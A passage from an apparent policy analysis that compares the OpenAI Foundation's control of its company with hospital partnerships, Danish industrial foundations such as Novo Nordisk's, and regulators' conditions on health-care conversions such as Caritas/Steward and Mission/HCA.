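| Day-to-day manager | Unrelated company | Chain's subsidiary | Chain's subsidiary | Chain's subsidiary |
| Manager's contract | 5 years, renewed by mutual consent | 5 years, renewed by the manager alone | At least 15 years, extended by the manager alone | Until 2050 |
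| Tax exemption | Kept | Lost | Refused | Kept, after a jury trial |

### Austin since the verdict

The partnership with HCA has lasted three decades. In its most recent public tax return, the *2024 Form 990* (2025), St. David's Foundation still describes itself as a general and limited partner that "controls hospitals". The foundation has a reason to claim control, because its tax exemption may depend on it.

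St. David's Foundation reported $209.6 million in program revenue for 2024, which was 96 percent of its total revenue and presumably its share of the hospitals' income. It gave $86.5 million in grants and spent about $10 million on a free dental service that sends vans to schools. Its net assets rose to $1.93 billion. For 2021, its *2021 990 Foundation Public Disclosure Copy* (2023) lists $174.1 million from the hospitals and $82.0 million in grants.

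The partnership has worked very well as a way of funding health care for the poor. The returns do not show whether the charity has ever made the hospitals do something that HCA opposed. It might hesitate to do so, since the returns show that nearly all its income comes from the business it would have to confront. The OpenAI Foundation's stock gives it a similar reason to hesitate.

### Denver and the sale of a partner's share

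HCA's Denver partnership, HealthONE, began in 1995. A nonprofit stayed on as part-owner with seats on the board, and HCA ran the hospitals. By 2011 the nonprofit, now the Colorado Health Foundation, held about 40 percent. That October HCA bought the stake for $1.45 billion, which implies that the whole business's equity was worth about $3.6 billion.

The purchase gave HCA the rest of the profits and freed it from a partner who could object. The foundation received $1.45 billion, so its wealth no longer depended on one company. If it spends 5 percent a year, it can make about $73 million in annual grants. In 2026 HCA owns the Denver hospitals, and the foundation makes health grants in Colorado but has no part in running the hospitals.

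A charity in this position can gain influence by threatening not to sell, but only until it sells. The OpenAI Foundation would be in the same position only if it gave up its Class N shares.

Linda Miller, who spoke for about 150 hospital boards, thought that many charities had been underpaid when they formed the partnerships. She argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *IRS Rules on Hospital Partnerships* that the chains were getting as much control as full owners for about half the price. If she was right, these charities gave away the control premium and kept seats that were worth less than they seemed. A charity might recover some of that money in a later sale, as Denver's perhaps did, but it would still have lacked control until then.

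### Rhode Island and a 15 percent stake

CharterCARE was the weakest of these part-owners. In 2014 the nonprofit sold Roger Williams Medical Center and Our Lady of Fatima Hospital, both in the Providence area, to a new company run by Prospect Medical Holdings, a for-profit chain from California. Prospect took 85 percent of the new company, and CharterCARE kept 15 percent but held half the board seats. Prospect paid about $45 million and promised another $50 million for improvements. Rhode Island's attorney general and health department approved the sale with conditions.

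CharterCARE held half the seats on the local company's board but had no say at Prospect, the parent company, which made the most damaging decisions. In 2018 Prospect borrowed heavily and paid a $457 million dividend to its owners, chiefly a private equity firm. The Rhode Island board could not have stopped this, although the hospitals depended on Prospect's finances.

The nonprofit did not keep the benefit of its 15 percent stake either. The hospitals' old pension plan, which covered about 2,700 workers, collapsed into receivership in 2017. The receiver, a court-appointed official who recovers money for creditors, sued Prospect, CharterCARE and others. To settle its part of the case, the nonprofit agreed to hold its interest in the hospitals for the pensioners' benefit. From then on, the stake mattered mainly as a way to raise money for the pensions the old hospitals had promised.

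Rhode Island's government had more success. When the private equity firm wanted to leave in 2021, the change of ownership needed state approval. The attorney general, Peter Neronha, approved it on condition that about $80 million be set aside to protect the hospitals. He later sued over unpaid suppliers, and in 2024 a judge ordered Prospect to pay them. These measures kept money in the hospitals but couldn't make Prospect solvent, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 2025.

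The Centurion Foundation, a nonprofit, bought both hospitals in about March 2026, returning them to nonprofit ownership. Donnis (2026) reports in *After deal to keep hospitals open, Rhode Island union disputes closure* that six months later a major union was disputing the closure of a home health agency. The staff still object to how the owner runs the hospitals.

### The powers that had an effect

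The clearest successes came from powers that a charity could use alone, at a moment when the other side needed its consent. The Redlands directors could keep an operation out of the center by refusing to vote for it. Berger's *Rev. Rul. 98-15's impact* explains that a charity in Arlington, Virginia, and Columbia/HCA agreed beforehand to end their partnership if the IRS did not approve it. The IRS did not, and they began to undo the venture. Unlike the right to dissolve at St. David's, this agreement had a clear trigger that neither partner controlled.

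Powers that the charity could use only by confronting its partner did much less. St. David's could have dismissed a chief executive who had failed to produce the charity-care reports, but apparently did not act. The reports appeared only after the IRS, which could revoke the charity's tax exemption, began asking questions. The power to remove people is useful mainly to an owner willing to accept the disruption, and a partner that depends on the business for income is seldom willing to do so.

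A charity can also gain much from sole authority over the one subject it cares about, even when it holds only half the board seats. In a 2004 ruling, the IRS approved a 50-50 venture between a university and a company that ran video seminars for teachers, in which the university alone controlled the curriculum and the choice of instructors. The ruling concerned ventures that make up only a small part of a charity's work, according to a commentary on Mondaq, so it did not help hospitals that had put everything into a joint venture. But the ruling is the nearest tax-law parallel to the safety committee's authority at OpenAI.

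OpenAI's terms look strong beside these hospitals', because the Foundation appoints the whole board and so can start actions as well as block them, and no rival owner has a management contract until 2050. But they compare badly on independence. In the example the IRS approved, the charity appointed people with no business dealings with the hospital, whereas most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation also relies on the company's managers for information, which was one of the IRS's reasons for ruling against the charity in its other example.

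### Whether hospitals are easier to check

One could object that we can learn little about AI from these cases, because a hospital's duties are much easier to check. An emergency room either treats people who cannot pay or turns them away. Texas requires nonprofit hospitals to report their charity care and community benefits every year on a form from the state health department (Texas DSHS, 2025), so anyone can compare the totals from year to year. The policy that St. David's filed with Texas DSHS (2024) defines charity care as free or reduced-price care for patients who are poor or cannot afford their medical bills. There is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe enough to release, and most of the evidence stays inside the company.

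The objection is right that hospitals differ from AI companies, but the hospital record makes that difference more worrying for OpenAI. St. David's did not get a report that its own agreement required, and Redlands lost its right to supervise quality without its lawyers noticing. If charities missed failures that were not hard to check for, a part-time committee could easily overlook a safety test that a company had shortened or skipped.

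In one respect, though, an AI company is easier to supervise. Charity care consists of thousands of small decisions by admissions clerks and billing staff, which no board can review one by one. A major model release is a single event, which the Foundation's committee can block without watching every employee. The Redlands directors had a similar power, since they could keep out a new operation but could not change how the center treated its patients. But the number of engineers working on safeguards and the security of internal tests are closer to the daily management that Garza thought St. David's could not control.

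When it is hard to check whether a company has met a duty, the problem is greatest if an outsider has to enforce it. A Rhode Island judge could read unpaid invoices and order Prospect to pay them, but a San Francisco judge would find it much harder to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were adequate, and would probably defer to the company's experts. The committee avoids this problem because it can require a delay without first proving anything to a court.

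OpenAI and the states could narrow the gap by adding measurable duties. For example, the company could promise to give the committee its test results 30 days before a release and to record every request for more time. A judge could enforce that promise about as easily as a hospital's duty to file a charity-care report.

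## Companies a foundation controls with a minority of the equity

The insurers' foundations had most of the stock and the hospital charities had up to half of the board seats, but neither could choose most of a company's directors. Some foundations in Northern Europe can, with only about a quarter of the stock. *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023) calls foundations that own companies "industrial foundations" and notes that they are rare worldwide, since private individuals ultimately own most businesses. They are most common in Denmark, where the best recent example of one overruling a company's board also took place.

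### How 28 percent of the stock carries 77 percent of the votes

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which dates from 1924, controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation owns all of Novo Holdings, an investment company that reports having 28.1 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares and 77.3 percent of its votes. Novo Holdings also has 25.5 percent of the shares and 63.4 percent of the votes in Novonesis, a biotechnology company.

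The foundation's share of the votes exceeds its share of the equity because Novo Nordisk has two classes of stock. Novo Holdings owns all the A shares, which each carry ten times as many votes as the B shares that trade on the stock exchange. If Novo Nordisk had 100 shares, made up of 24 A shares with ten votes each and 76 B shares with one vote each, there would be 316 votes in all. Through Novo Holdings, the foundation would own the 24 A shares and about four B shares, which together carry 244 votes, or 77 percent. At ten votes to one, an owner with only A shares needs just over 9 percent of the stock for a majority of the votes.

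The OpenAI Foundation's 26 percent of the equity at closing was close to the Novo Nordisk Foundation's share, and both foundations can fill a board without owning most of the company. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation's votes come with its stock, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's power comes from separate Class N shares. The Danish foundation also has less power over its company's articles. Electing directors takes only a simple majority of votes, but according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance* statement, changing the articles takes two-thirds of both the votes cast and the capital represented. If every shareholder took part, the foundation would need support from the holders of about 54 percent of the remaining stock.

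### The board dispute of 2025

Weight-loss drugs briefly made Novo Nordisk the most valuable company in Europe. Then its American rival Eli Lilly overtook it, and sales of copycat drugs surged when Novo Nordisk could not make enough Wegovy. In August 2025 the company replaced its chief executive with Maziar Mike Doustdar, who planned to cut 11 percent of the workforce. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had run the company from 2000 to 2016 and had chaired the Novo Nordisk Foundation since 2018, joined the company's board as an observer.

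On 21 October 2025 the chair, Helge Lund, announced that he was leaving. He and the foundation both said that the board had proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity, and that the foundation wanted to replace many more. Sørensen told analysts, "It was a matter of speed and scope, basically, that we disagreed on" (Hipwell and Parker, 2025, *Novo chairman to step down in board rift over pace of change*). He thought the board had been slow to recognize how the American market was changing and had let the company expand too far, which he called "a huge failure".

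The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) said it did not want to wait for the annual meeting in March because the company's market was moving so quickly. It proposed Sørensen as chair for two to three years, during which he would help the new management regain growth and find his own successor. It also said it fully supported Doustdar and his plans.

Lund decided not to stand again, as did the vice chair and five independent directors. The company's announcement (Novo Nordisk, 2025) lists the foundation's "control of the majority of votes" among the things the board considered in calling a special meeting. The foundation would have won any contest by more than three to one, so the directors had little reason to force one. On 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, shareholders elected Sørensen and three other new directors.

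In this case, a foundation with a minority of the equity openly disagreed with a company's board and got its way. None of the insurers' foundations is known to have done this. But the foundation supported the chief executive's strategy and overruled only the directors. It changed who supervised management but, as far as outsiders can tell, didn't make managers do anything they opposed. OpenAI's nonprofit attempted something harder in November 2023, when it dismissed a chief executive who had the support of staff and investors.

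The two Danish boards could also disagree in public because they were mostly different people. Novo Nordisk's board included at least five independent directors and four elected by employees. All nine of OpenAI's company directors also sit on the Foundation's board, so a similar dispute would have to start within one group of people, and outsiders might never hear of it.

### Investors' reactions and the following year

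Novo Nordisk's shares fell 2.4 percent on the day of the announcement, after losing more than half their value in a year. Lars Hytting of ArthaScope, an investor in the company, compared the change to cutting off all contact with a former partner and said he could not recall such a large shake-up in nearly 20 years. Other shareholders were uneasy that one man would chair both the company and its controlling owner.

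Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the third-largest shareholder with 1.79 percent, decided to abstain and gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Norway's sovereign wealth fund to abstain from Novo Nordisk board vote* (2025). Bloomberg's *Norway wealth fund critical of Novo board shakeup* (2025) reported that the California teachers' pension fund planned to vote against the changes. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended abstaining because of "limited transparency and accountability to minority shareholders", as Asianet Newsable reported. None of this could affect the result. Sørensen promised at the meeting to look after the interests of all shareholders.

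After the vote, only two of the five shareholder-elected directors were independent. The board said it would raise the number of independent directors to at least four at the March 2026 meeting, where shareholders also re-elected Sørensen. That day he told reporters that the priority was to catch up with Eli Lilly in obesity and diabetes, although some investors wanted the company to diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Novo Says Priority Is Obesity Despite Investor Calls to Expand* (2026). So the foundation's chair now defends the company's strategy against its other owners, a role Lund had before him.

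Novo Nordisk's commercial results have been mixed. By mid-September 2026 its shares had lost nearly 15 percent since January, and it had just dropped two late-stage trials of a heart drug. But its weight-loss pill was outselling Eli Lilly's in the United States by hundreds of thousands of prescriptions a week (KSL, *Novo Nordisk rebrands as 'Novo', announces cultural reset*, 2026). In November the company raised its sales forecast for the year to between a 2 percent fall and a 2 percent rise, having previously warned of a fall of up to 6 percent (Morningstar, *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues*, 2026).

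On the day of the new forecast, *Otte udskiftninger på to år* ("Eight replacements in two years"; Jeppesen and Vestergaard, 2026) counted the finance chief as the eighth member of top management to leave or announce a departure since spring 2025. Some of those changes came before the foundation replaced the board, so the foundation isn't responsible for all of them.

### Bosch and Ford

Robert Bosch GmbH, the German maker of car parts and power tools, separates equity from votes more sharply than Novo Nordisk does. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation, owns about 94 percent of the equity but has no votes. The Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand has about 93 percent of the votes and almost none of the equity. The Bosch family has most of the rest. The arrangement dates from 1964. The Industrietreuhand's partners include people who have run the company. The Stiftung spends its dividends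 on health, education and international understanding.

OpenAI would look somewhat like Bosch if the Foundation kept its ordinary stock and gave its Class N shares to a separate trust. The trustees would lose no money if a release were halted, but they would still need a reason to put safety first. Bosch's trust, the Industrietreuhand, is mainly concerned with the long-term health of the business.

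The Ford Foundation owned most of a company's equity without controlling it. Edsel Ford founded it in 1936. After he and his father Henry died in the 1940s, it held about 88 percent of the Ford Motor Company's equity, all in non-voting stock, so it never had the votes to choose the company's directors. The family kept the votes and avoided a very large estate tax bill. The foundation became the richest in the country. It began selling its shares to the public in 1956 and had sold the last of them by 1974.

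Any influence seems to have run from the company to the foundation. Henry Ford II, who ran the company, headed the foundation in its early years and stayed on its board until 1976. In his resignation letter, he complained that the foundation's staff showed little appreciation of the capitalist system that had produced its money.

### What studies of Danish companies found

Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School has spent decades studying how foundation owners usually behave, which can't be inferred from one company's dispute. He uses Danish records that cover enough foundation-owned companies for statistical analysis.

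The most detailed comparison is by Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*. They took the companies that foundations controlled in 2003 from an official register, removed financial firms and very small ones, and followed the remaining 394 until 2012, comparing them with about 50,000 other companies. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees, against 38 for the others, so the researchers also compared them separately with large companies and with family-owned ones.

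| Average or share | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation, percentage points) | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| Companies that closed | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Top managers leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Equity as a share of total assets | 52% | 42% |
| Index of long-term behavior, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Thomsen and colleagues found that managers left foundation-owned companies less often, after adjusting for the number of managers and for differences such as size and industry. The unadjusted figures seem to show more turnover because these companies have more managers. The evidence for lower turnover was weaker in the comparison with family firms. Foundation-owned companies also survived longer, although after adjustment they were not significantly less likely to close than family firms.

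These companies fund themselves with a higher share of equity and borrow less, which makes them safer in a downturn. The difference in long-term behavior is statistically reliable but very small. The index combines nine accounting measures, such as spending on research and equipment, none of which covers product safety.

Foundation-owned companies are more profitable than economists might expect, given that a foundation has no owners to demand a dividend. *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than the rest. Later studies mostly found them about as profitable as investor-owned companies. The review chapter *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) adds that they pay employees well and fire them less often, but warns that success depends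 on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

A comparison of foundations with one another is more relevant to OpenAI. Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* examined 113 Danish companies and found that they performed better when the foundation was more distant from the company's management, as measured by features such as how separate the two boards were. Their explanation is that directors further from the business look at it more as an outside owner would. The finding is about profits, and a safety committee also needs to know the business well. Still, the finding does not favor an arrangement in which every company director also sits on the foundation's board.

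None of this work can show that foundation ownership caused the differences. Founders chose which companies to give to foundations, and they are more likely to give a stable, profitable company with little debt than a struggling one, so the low borrowing may have come before the foundation. The sample also began with foundations that still controlled a company in 2003, so it left out any whose companies had failed earlier. Comparing companies of similar size removes some of this bias but cannot adjust for founders' reasons for choosing a foundation.

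Another kind of selection matters more for OpenAI: Thomsen and colleagues left out foundations whose main purpose was charitable and for which business was secondary. Most of the owners they studied had charters directing them to preserve the company, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's duty is to humanity, and the OpenAI Charter includes the possibility that the company might stop competing and help a rival. Evidence that foundations keep companies alive is therefore little help in predicting whether this one would ever put the company at risk for the sake of safety.

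The researchers may also have a conflict of interest. In a *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen and colleagues disclosed that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant of about 1 million Danish kroner to Thomsen. The data came from an official register and company accounts, which makes the results easier to check, but few researchers outside this group have studied the subject. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022), in *Enterprise Foundations*, call the literature limited but growing.

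### Why American foundations rarely control companies

Foundations that owned businesses were once common in the United States too. Congress came to suspect that rich families were using them to keep control of companies while avoiding tax, and that the foundations' managers cared more about the businesses than about charity. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 added section 4943 to the Internal Revenue Code, which limits how much of a business a private foundation can own.

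A foundation and its insiders, such as its major donors, their families and its managers, can generally hold no more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock between them. If a founder's family holds 15 percent of the votes, the foundation can hold only 5 percent. The limit rises to 35 percent if unrelated people have effective control of the company. A foundation can own non-voting stock only if its insiders hold no more than 20 percent of the votes, which rules out arrangements like the Ford family's.

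A foundation that receives too much stock as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess, and the IRS can allow five more for a very large gift. After that it owes a tax of 10 percent of the value of the excess each year, and then a tax of 200 percent if it still doesn't sell. In 2018 Congress made an exception for companies such as the food maker Newman's Own, in which a foundation owns all the voting stock and all the profits go to charity. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77 percent of the votes, but outside shareholders receive most of the dividends, so it could not exist in its present form as an American private foundation.

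The limit does not bind the OpenAI Foundation, because the law treats it as a public charity. The trust that supports the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania is also exempt, because schools count as public charities. It controls the Hershey chocolate company with about four-fifths of the votes and a minority of the equity. In 2002 the trust tried to sell the company to diversify, but the state's attorney general went to court to stop it, and the trust gave up the sale. A state can therefore sometimes stop a charity from selling its controlling stake, even when the trustees want to sell.

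If the OpenAI Foundation ever became a private foundation, it would be far above the 20 percent limit on voting stock, even if it sold all its ordinary stock. Tax regulations measure voting stock mainly by the power to elect directors, and the Class N shares carry that power over every seat. The 2018 exception would not help, because OpenAI's profits also belong to its investors.

A charity that relies on the usual test for public charity status must normally get at least a third of its support from the public or government, averaged over five years. Dividends count toward total support but not toward the public's share, and gains from selling stock don't count toward either. Large dividends from OpenAI could therefore threaten the Foundation's status if it relied on this test, so its control of the company depends on its tax classification as well as on the 2025 agreements.

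### Safety and ethics

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has used its votes on leadership and strategy, but there is much less evidence that it has used them on ethical questions. One shareholder proposed that the company cut the price of insulin and its other products whenever its return on equity exceeded 7 percent. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Novo Nordisk A/S* voting record shows that management opposed the proposal and that the Norwegian fund voted against it. The proposal failed, although the foundation had enough votes to pass it alone. The proposal was extreme, since Novo Nordisk's usual return is many times higher than 7 percent, so a foundation that cared about poor patients could still have rejected it. But passing it would also have cost the foundation a great deal of money. The foundation's grants depend partly on the results of Novo Holdings, which received 15.4 billion kroner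 from Novo Nordisk and Novonesis in 2025, according to Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025*.

In March 2023 the British drug industry's trade association suspended Novo Nordisk for two years because the company had sponsored weight-loss courses for health professionals without making its role clear. Lund remained chair for more than two years afterward, and when the foundation replaced him, it cited markets and the pace of change. The foundation may have raised the suspension in private.

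In 2019 German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million for poor supervision of the engine software it had supplied to carmakers, some of which used it to cheat on diesel emissions tests. The Industrietreuhand's voting control had not prevented the problem, and the charity had no votes with which to respond.

One reason for this thin record is that others were responsible for checking safety. Regulators decide whether Novo Nordisk can sell a drug, after trials that can take years. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated objectives are to give its companies a stable basis and to support research, hospitals and social causes. They don't include supervising the safety of the companies' products. No American agency has to approve an AI model before its release, so the OpenAI Foundation has more need to intervene.

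The Novo Nordisk Foundation also acted on an obvious signal, since the share price had already fallen by more than half. A dangerous model might raise OpenAI's share price until it caused harm, so an owner that relied on the price would have no reason to step in beforehand.

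## The conditions regulators attached to health conversions, and how they were enforced

Officials who approved the sale of a nonprofit hospital or insurer to a for-profit company required the buyer to make promises and kept the right to enforce them. They rarely expected the charity to protect patients afterward. California and Delaware used the same method with OpenAI in 2025. Some of the health promises are more than twenty years old, which is long enough to see what happened to them.

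### What the conditions covered

In 2010 Massachusetts had to decide whether Caritas Christi, a Catholic charity with six hospitals, could sell itself to Steward Health Care, a company backed by the private equity firm Cerberus. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) lists the terms, which include most types of conditions regulators use.

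Regulators usually start with the price. The attorney general, Martha Coakley, got Steward to raise its price by $45 million, to $495 million. No foundation received this money, because Steward paid by taking over the pensions of about 13,000 current and former employees and paying off nearly all the charity's debts.

Steward also promised to spend or commit at least $400 million on capital projects within four years. If it fell short, it had to give the difference to a charitable foundation chosen by the attorney general. If it had spent or committed only $330 million, it would have owed $70 million, and nobody would have had to prove how much harm the shortfall had caused.

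Regulators also try to keep the charity that receives the money independent of the company that pays it. Coakley planned to choose the foundation with advice from a committee of health officials, health care providers and people from the affected communities. California's regulators had gone further in the 1990s, when they recovered Blue Cross of California's $3.2 billion. They hired consultants to advise on the governance of the two new foundations as well as on the price, according to Consumer Reports. Former Blue Cross directors still held most of the board seats at one of the foundations at first.

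Regulators can check whether a company is keeping its promises by requiring reports or sending in outside monitors. Blue Cross of California's *Undertakings to California Department of Managed Health Care* (2004) required the insurer to report each year on its compliance with every promise and to pay for the state's audits. Steward paid $1.5 million toward five years of monitoring by the attorney general and the state health department.

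Nearly all the important promises had an end date, usually three to ten years away, and few carried a penalty of their own. One exception was Steward's agreement to run the hospitals by Catholic rules. Steward could drop the rules if it found them too burdensome and paid $25 million to a charity named by the archdiocese. That is closer to a price than a penalty, since Steward could decide for itself whether dropping the rules was worth the money.

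### Kansas refuses Anthem

A regulator who distrusts promises can refuse the deal. Maryland rejected CareFirst's conversion mainly over the price and the executives' bonuses, whereas Kansas turned down a buyer because of what the buyer would probably do with the company.

In May 2001 the Indiana insurer Anthem agreed to pay $190 million for Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas, which covered more than 715,000 people and had 67 percent of the market where it operated. The money would have gone to policyholders rather than to a charity, because the Kansas insurer had already settled its charitable obligations by putting $75 million into a health foundation.

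Kansas's insurance commissioner, Kathleen Sebelius, rejected Anthem's acquisition of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas on 11 February 2002. Her findings appear in the Kansas Supreme Court's decision in *Blue Cross & Blue Shield of Kansas, Inc. v. Praeger*. Her first concern was the insurer's surplus, the money it holds beyond what it expects to owe. The deal would have paid $131 million of the $286 million surplus to policyholders, and she expected Anthem to take out more, leaving between $90 million and $112.5 million.

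Sebelius also expected premiums to rise. The Kansas insurer had been spending about $102 on claims and overhead for every $100 it collected, and it covered the gap from its investments and surplus. Anthem would have wanted to keep at least $2.50 of every $100, while its competitors kept $4.50 to $5. Across the whole business, Anthem would have had to charge about $104.60 where the insurer had charged $100. Large employers could easily go elsewhere, so the increases would fall on individuals and small businesses. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers calculated that their premiums would have to rise 14 percent faster than medical costs alone required, though about half of that would have happened anyway under the insurer's own plan to break even by 2005. A team advising Sebelius put the extra cost at $248 million over five years, according to KFF Health News' *Kansas Supreme Court Upholds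 Ruling Blocking Sale of BlueCross BlueShield of Kansas*.

Anthem had little basis for arguing that its profit would come from cutting costs. It spent about 11.5 percent of its income on administration, compared with about 9 percent at the Kansas insurer, and Sebelius found no substantial evidence of how it would save money.

A district judge overturned the refusal that June. He reasoned that other customers were unlawfully subsidizing the cheap policies for individuals and small businesses, so Anthem would only have brought prices into line with the law sooner. The reduced surplus would still have exceeded the legal minimum. He also pointed out that Anthem could not raise premiums or withdraw surplus without the commissioner's approval, so she could block either step when Anthem proposed it.

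The last of these arguments is the best, because it would let a regulator approve almost any deal and handle problems later. But a later commissioner might have found it hard to refuse the state's dominant insurer a premium increase once its reserves had shrunk. On 6 August 2003 the Kansas Supreme Court reinstated the commissioner's refusal. It held that a takeover did not necessarily serve policyholders just because it met the legal minimums, and that a commissioner could judge a buyer by its stated or intended plans. Anthem then gave up the takeover. The refusal needed no monitoring and could not expire, but it also made the forecast impossible to test.

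### Anthem buys WellPoint

Anthem did better in California, where it agreed in October 2003 to buy WellPoint, which had grown out of Blue Cross of California. The charity that once owned 80 percent of WellPoint had sold most of its stock years earlier, so the state's regulators had to bargain without the charity.

The Department of Managed Health Care oversaw the plans of about 90 percent of WellPoint's California members, and the elected insurance commissioner, John Garamendi, oversaw the rest, which belonged to a WellPoint subsidiary called Blue Cross Life & Health. On 23 July 2004 the department's director, Cindy Ehnes, conditionally approved WellPoint's merger with Anthem, and Garamendi rejected his part of it the same day. KFF Health News' *California Insurance Commissioner Blocks Part of Anthem-WellPoint Deal* reported that he thought Anthem would use up to $400 million a year of Californians'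 premiums to pay for the merger in its first three years, and that he objected to the payouts for WellPoint's executives. Garamendi couldn't forbid the merger itself, but he could keep Anthem from taking over the subsidiary, which was enough to hold up the whole deal.

Anthem sued Garamendi in August and dropped the suit in November, after negotiating a larger package. Ehnes had obtained pledges of $132 million, and Garamendi raised the total to $265 million. According to KFF Health News' *California Insurance Commissioner Approves Anthem-WellPoint Merger*, the money included $35 million for clinics and $30 million for both nurse training and enrolling low-income families in public insurance. The other $200 million would come from Anthem's investment portfolio and be invested in hospitals and poor communities. Anthem would presumably still own those investments, so the gifts came to about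 $65 million on a merger worth $18.4 billion.

Garamendi's refusal also helped other states. Georgia's commissioner, John Oxendine, withdrew his approval that July, and the state obtained money for rural health and medical schools before the merger closed, according to KFF Health News' *Anthem-WellPoint Merger Finalized After Deal To Give Georgia Funds for Rural Health*.

Anthem and Blue Cross of California signed 28 undertakings for Ehnes's department, and the limits in them probably mattered more than the gifts. From 2004 to 2006, Blue Cross could not send its parent more than 79 percent of the previous year's operating income. That cap was the average share of profit Blue Cross had paid out over the previous four years, and anyone with the accounts could check it.

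An early draft of the conditions was much weaker. Consumer advocate Jerry Flanagan pointed out that it required reserves of only about $420 million, which would have let Anthem take about $650 million out of the California insurer, Blue Cross (The Indianapolis Star's *California issues demands on execs' compensation, Blue's profits*). The signed version kept that minimum but also barred Blue Cross from making payments to its parent that would leave it with less than a month and a half of expenses in cash and similar assets, which was about $1.17 billion at the time.

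Californians cared most about Anthem's promise that premiums would not rise "as a result of the Merger", but it was harder to check. Premiums rise in most years anyway because medical costs do, so the state could prove a breach only by showing that the merger had caused a particular increase. Each year the company had to file an actuary's certificate that no rate for individuals or small businesses included a charge for financing the merger, but it could do so truthfully and still raise its prices steeply. The promises to keep serving the poor applied only if market and economic conditions stayed the same.

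In February 2010 the company, by then called Anthem Blue Cross in California, announced increases of up to 39 percent for some individual customers and blamed medical costs. An independent actuary working for the state, who had access to the company's figures, found errors in its calculations, which led the company to withdraw the increases that spring. The dividend limits had ended more than three years before the announcement, and the merger promise would have been little help, since Anthem did not say it was recovering the cost of the merger.

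### Caritas Christi and Steward

Massachusetts does not let a charity sell itself to a for-profit company just because private owners might run it better. Caritas had to show that it could not practicably continue as a charity. Coakley accepted this, because without the sale Caritas would probably have had to close at least one hospital and leave its pensions badly underfunded. That weakened her bargaining position, because refusing the sale would have hurt the patients and workers she was trying to protect.

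She still obtained substantial restrictions. For three years Steward could not close a hospital, sell one, list its stock or borrow money to pay its owners. For the next two years it could close a hospital only after two consecutive years of losses, an 18-month review and six months' notice. The sale took effect on 6 November 2010, so the ban on closures ended in November 2013 and the later limits on closures ended in November 2015.

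In 2016 Steward raised about $1.25 billion from a property company, mostly by selling or mortgaging its hospital buildings, and used part of the money to pay its owners. The hospitals then had to pay rent on buildings they had owned. Coakley's conditions covered this kind of payout only until 2013.

Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. That August it closed Carney Hospital in Boston, one of the original six. Norwood Hospital had been shut since a flood in 2020, and other operators took over the remaining four. In July 2025 Steward, by then working to repay its creditors, sued its founder, Ralph de la Torre, over payments that included a $111 million dividend in 2021. The 2010 conditions play no part in the suit.

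Better monitoring would probably not have prevented the damage Steward did, because the limits had expired by then. A limit on sales and dividends that lasted as long as Steward ran the hospitals might have prevented it, though the company might then have refused to buy them.

### Mission Hospital and HCA

HCA, the chain that runs St. David's hospitals in Austin, bought the nonprofit Mission Health in Asheville, North Carolina, in early 2019 for about $1.5 billion. The proceeds funded a new foundation, Dogwood Health Trust, which owns no part of the hospitals. According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Sues HCA* (2023), state law allowed Attorney General Josh Stein only a limited review, and he found the price fair.

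Stein also got HCA to accept an independent monitor, extend some promises from 2024 to 2029 and let the attorney general enforce the agreement if Dogwood did not. But he did not change the most important clause, under which HCA "shall not discontinue the provision of" listed services, including emergency and cancer care, at Mission Hospital for ten years.

The negotiators knew the clause was vague. Their emails appear in the North Carolina Business Court's *Order and Opinion on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment and Motion to Exclude* (2026). Mission's chief executive, Ronald Paulus, wanted the list to describe the hospital in general terms so that the hospital would stay much as it was, but HCA wanted a literal list. Paulus gave way, which he called "incredibly painful," and said he was trusting HCA to use common sense and continue obvious services. During the state's review, one of Stein's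 lawyers told colleagues that Mission's board believed HCA had agreed to maintain current levels of service, but "that's not what the APA [purchase agreement] says."

Oncologists employed by Mission saw 128 new cancer patients in December 2022 and 10 a year later, after a large group of cancer doctors had ended its contract and the hospital's own oncologist had resigned. A nurse testified that one or two nurses might have 20 to 40 patients in one new part of the emergency department. According to Asheville Watchdog's *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*, federal inspectors found that conditions put patients in "immediate jeopardy" and linked four deaths in two years to the failures. *The murky future of Mission* (Livingston, 2026) reported that Mission had received four such warnings in five years by June 2026.

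The monitoring built into the sale did not raise the same alarm. Each year the hospital's chief executive signed a form attesting that the listed services "were continuously offered". A hospital can truthfully attest to that even if patients wait dangerously long in its emergency department. When Stein sued, an HCA spokeswoman cited the independent monitor in the company's defense.

Stein notified Dogwood of the suspected breaches in October 2023 and sued HCA on its behalf on 14 December. HCA answered in a court filing that the agreement was "silent as to the quantity or quality of services required" (Jones, *HCA, Responding to Stein Lawsuit, Says it Never Committed to Quality Care*). Stein's successor, Jeff Jackson, took over the case.

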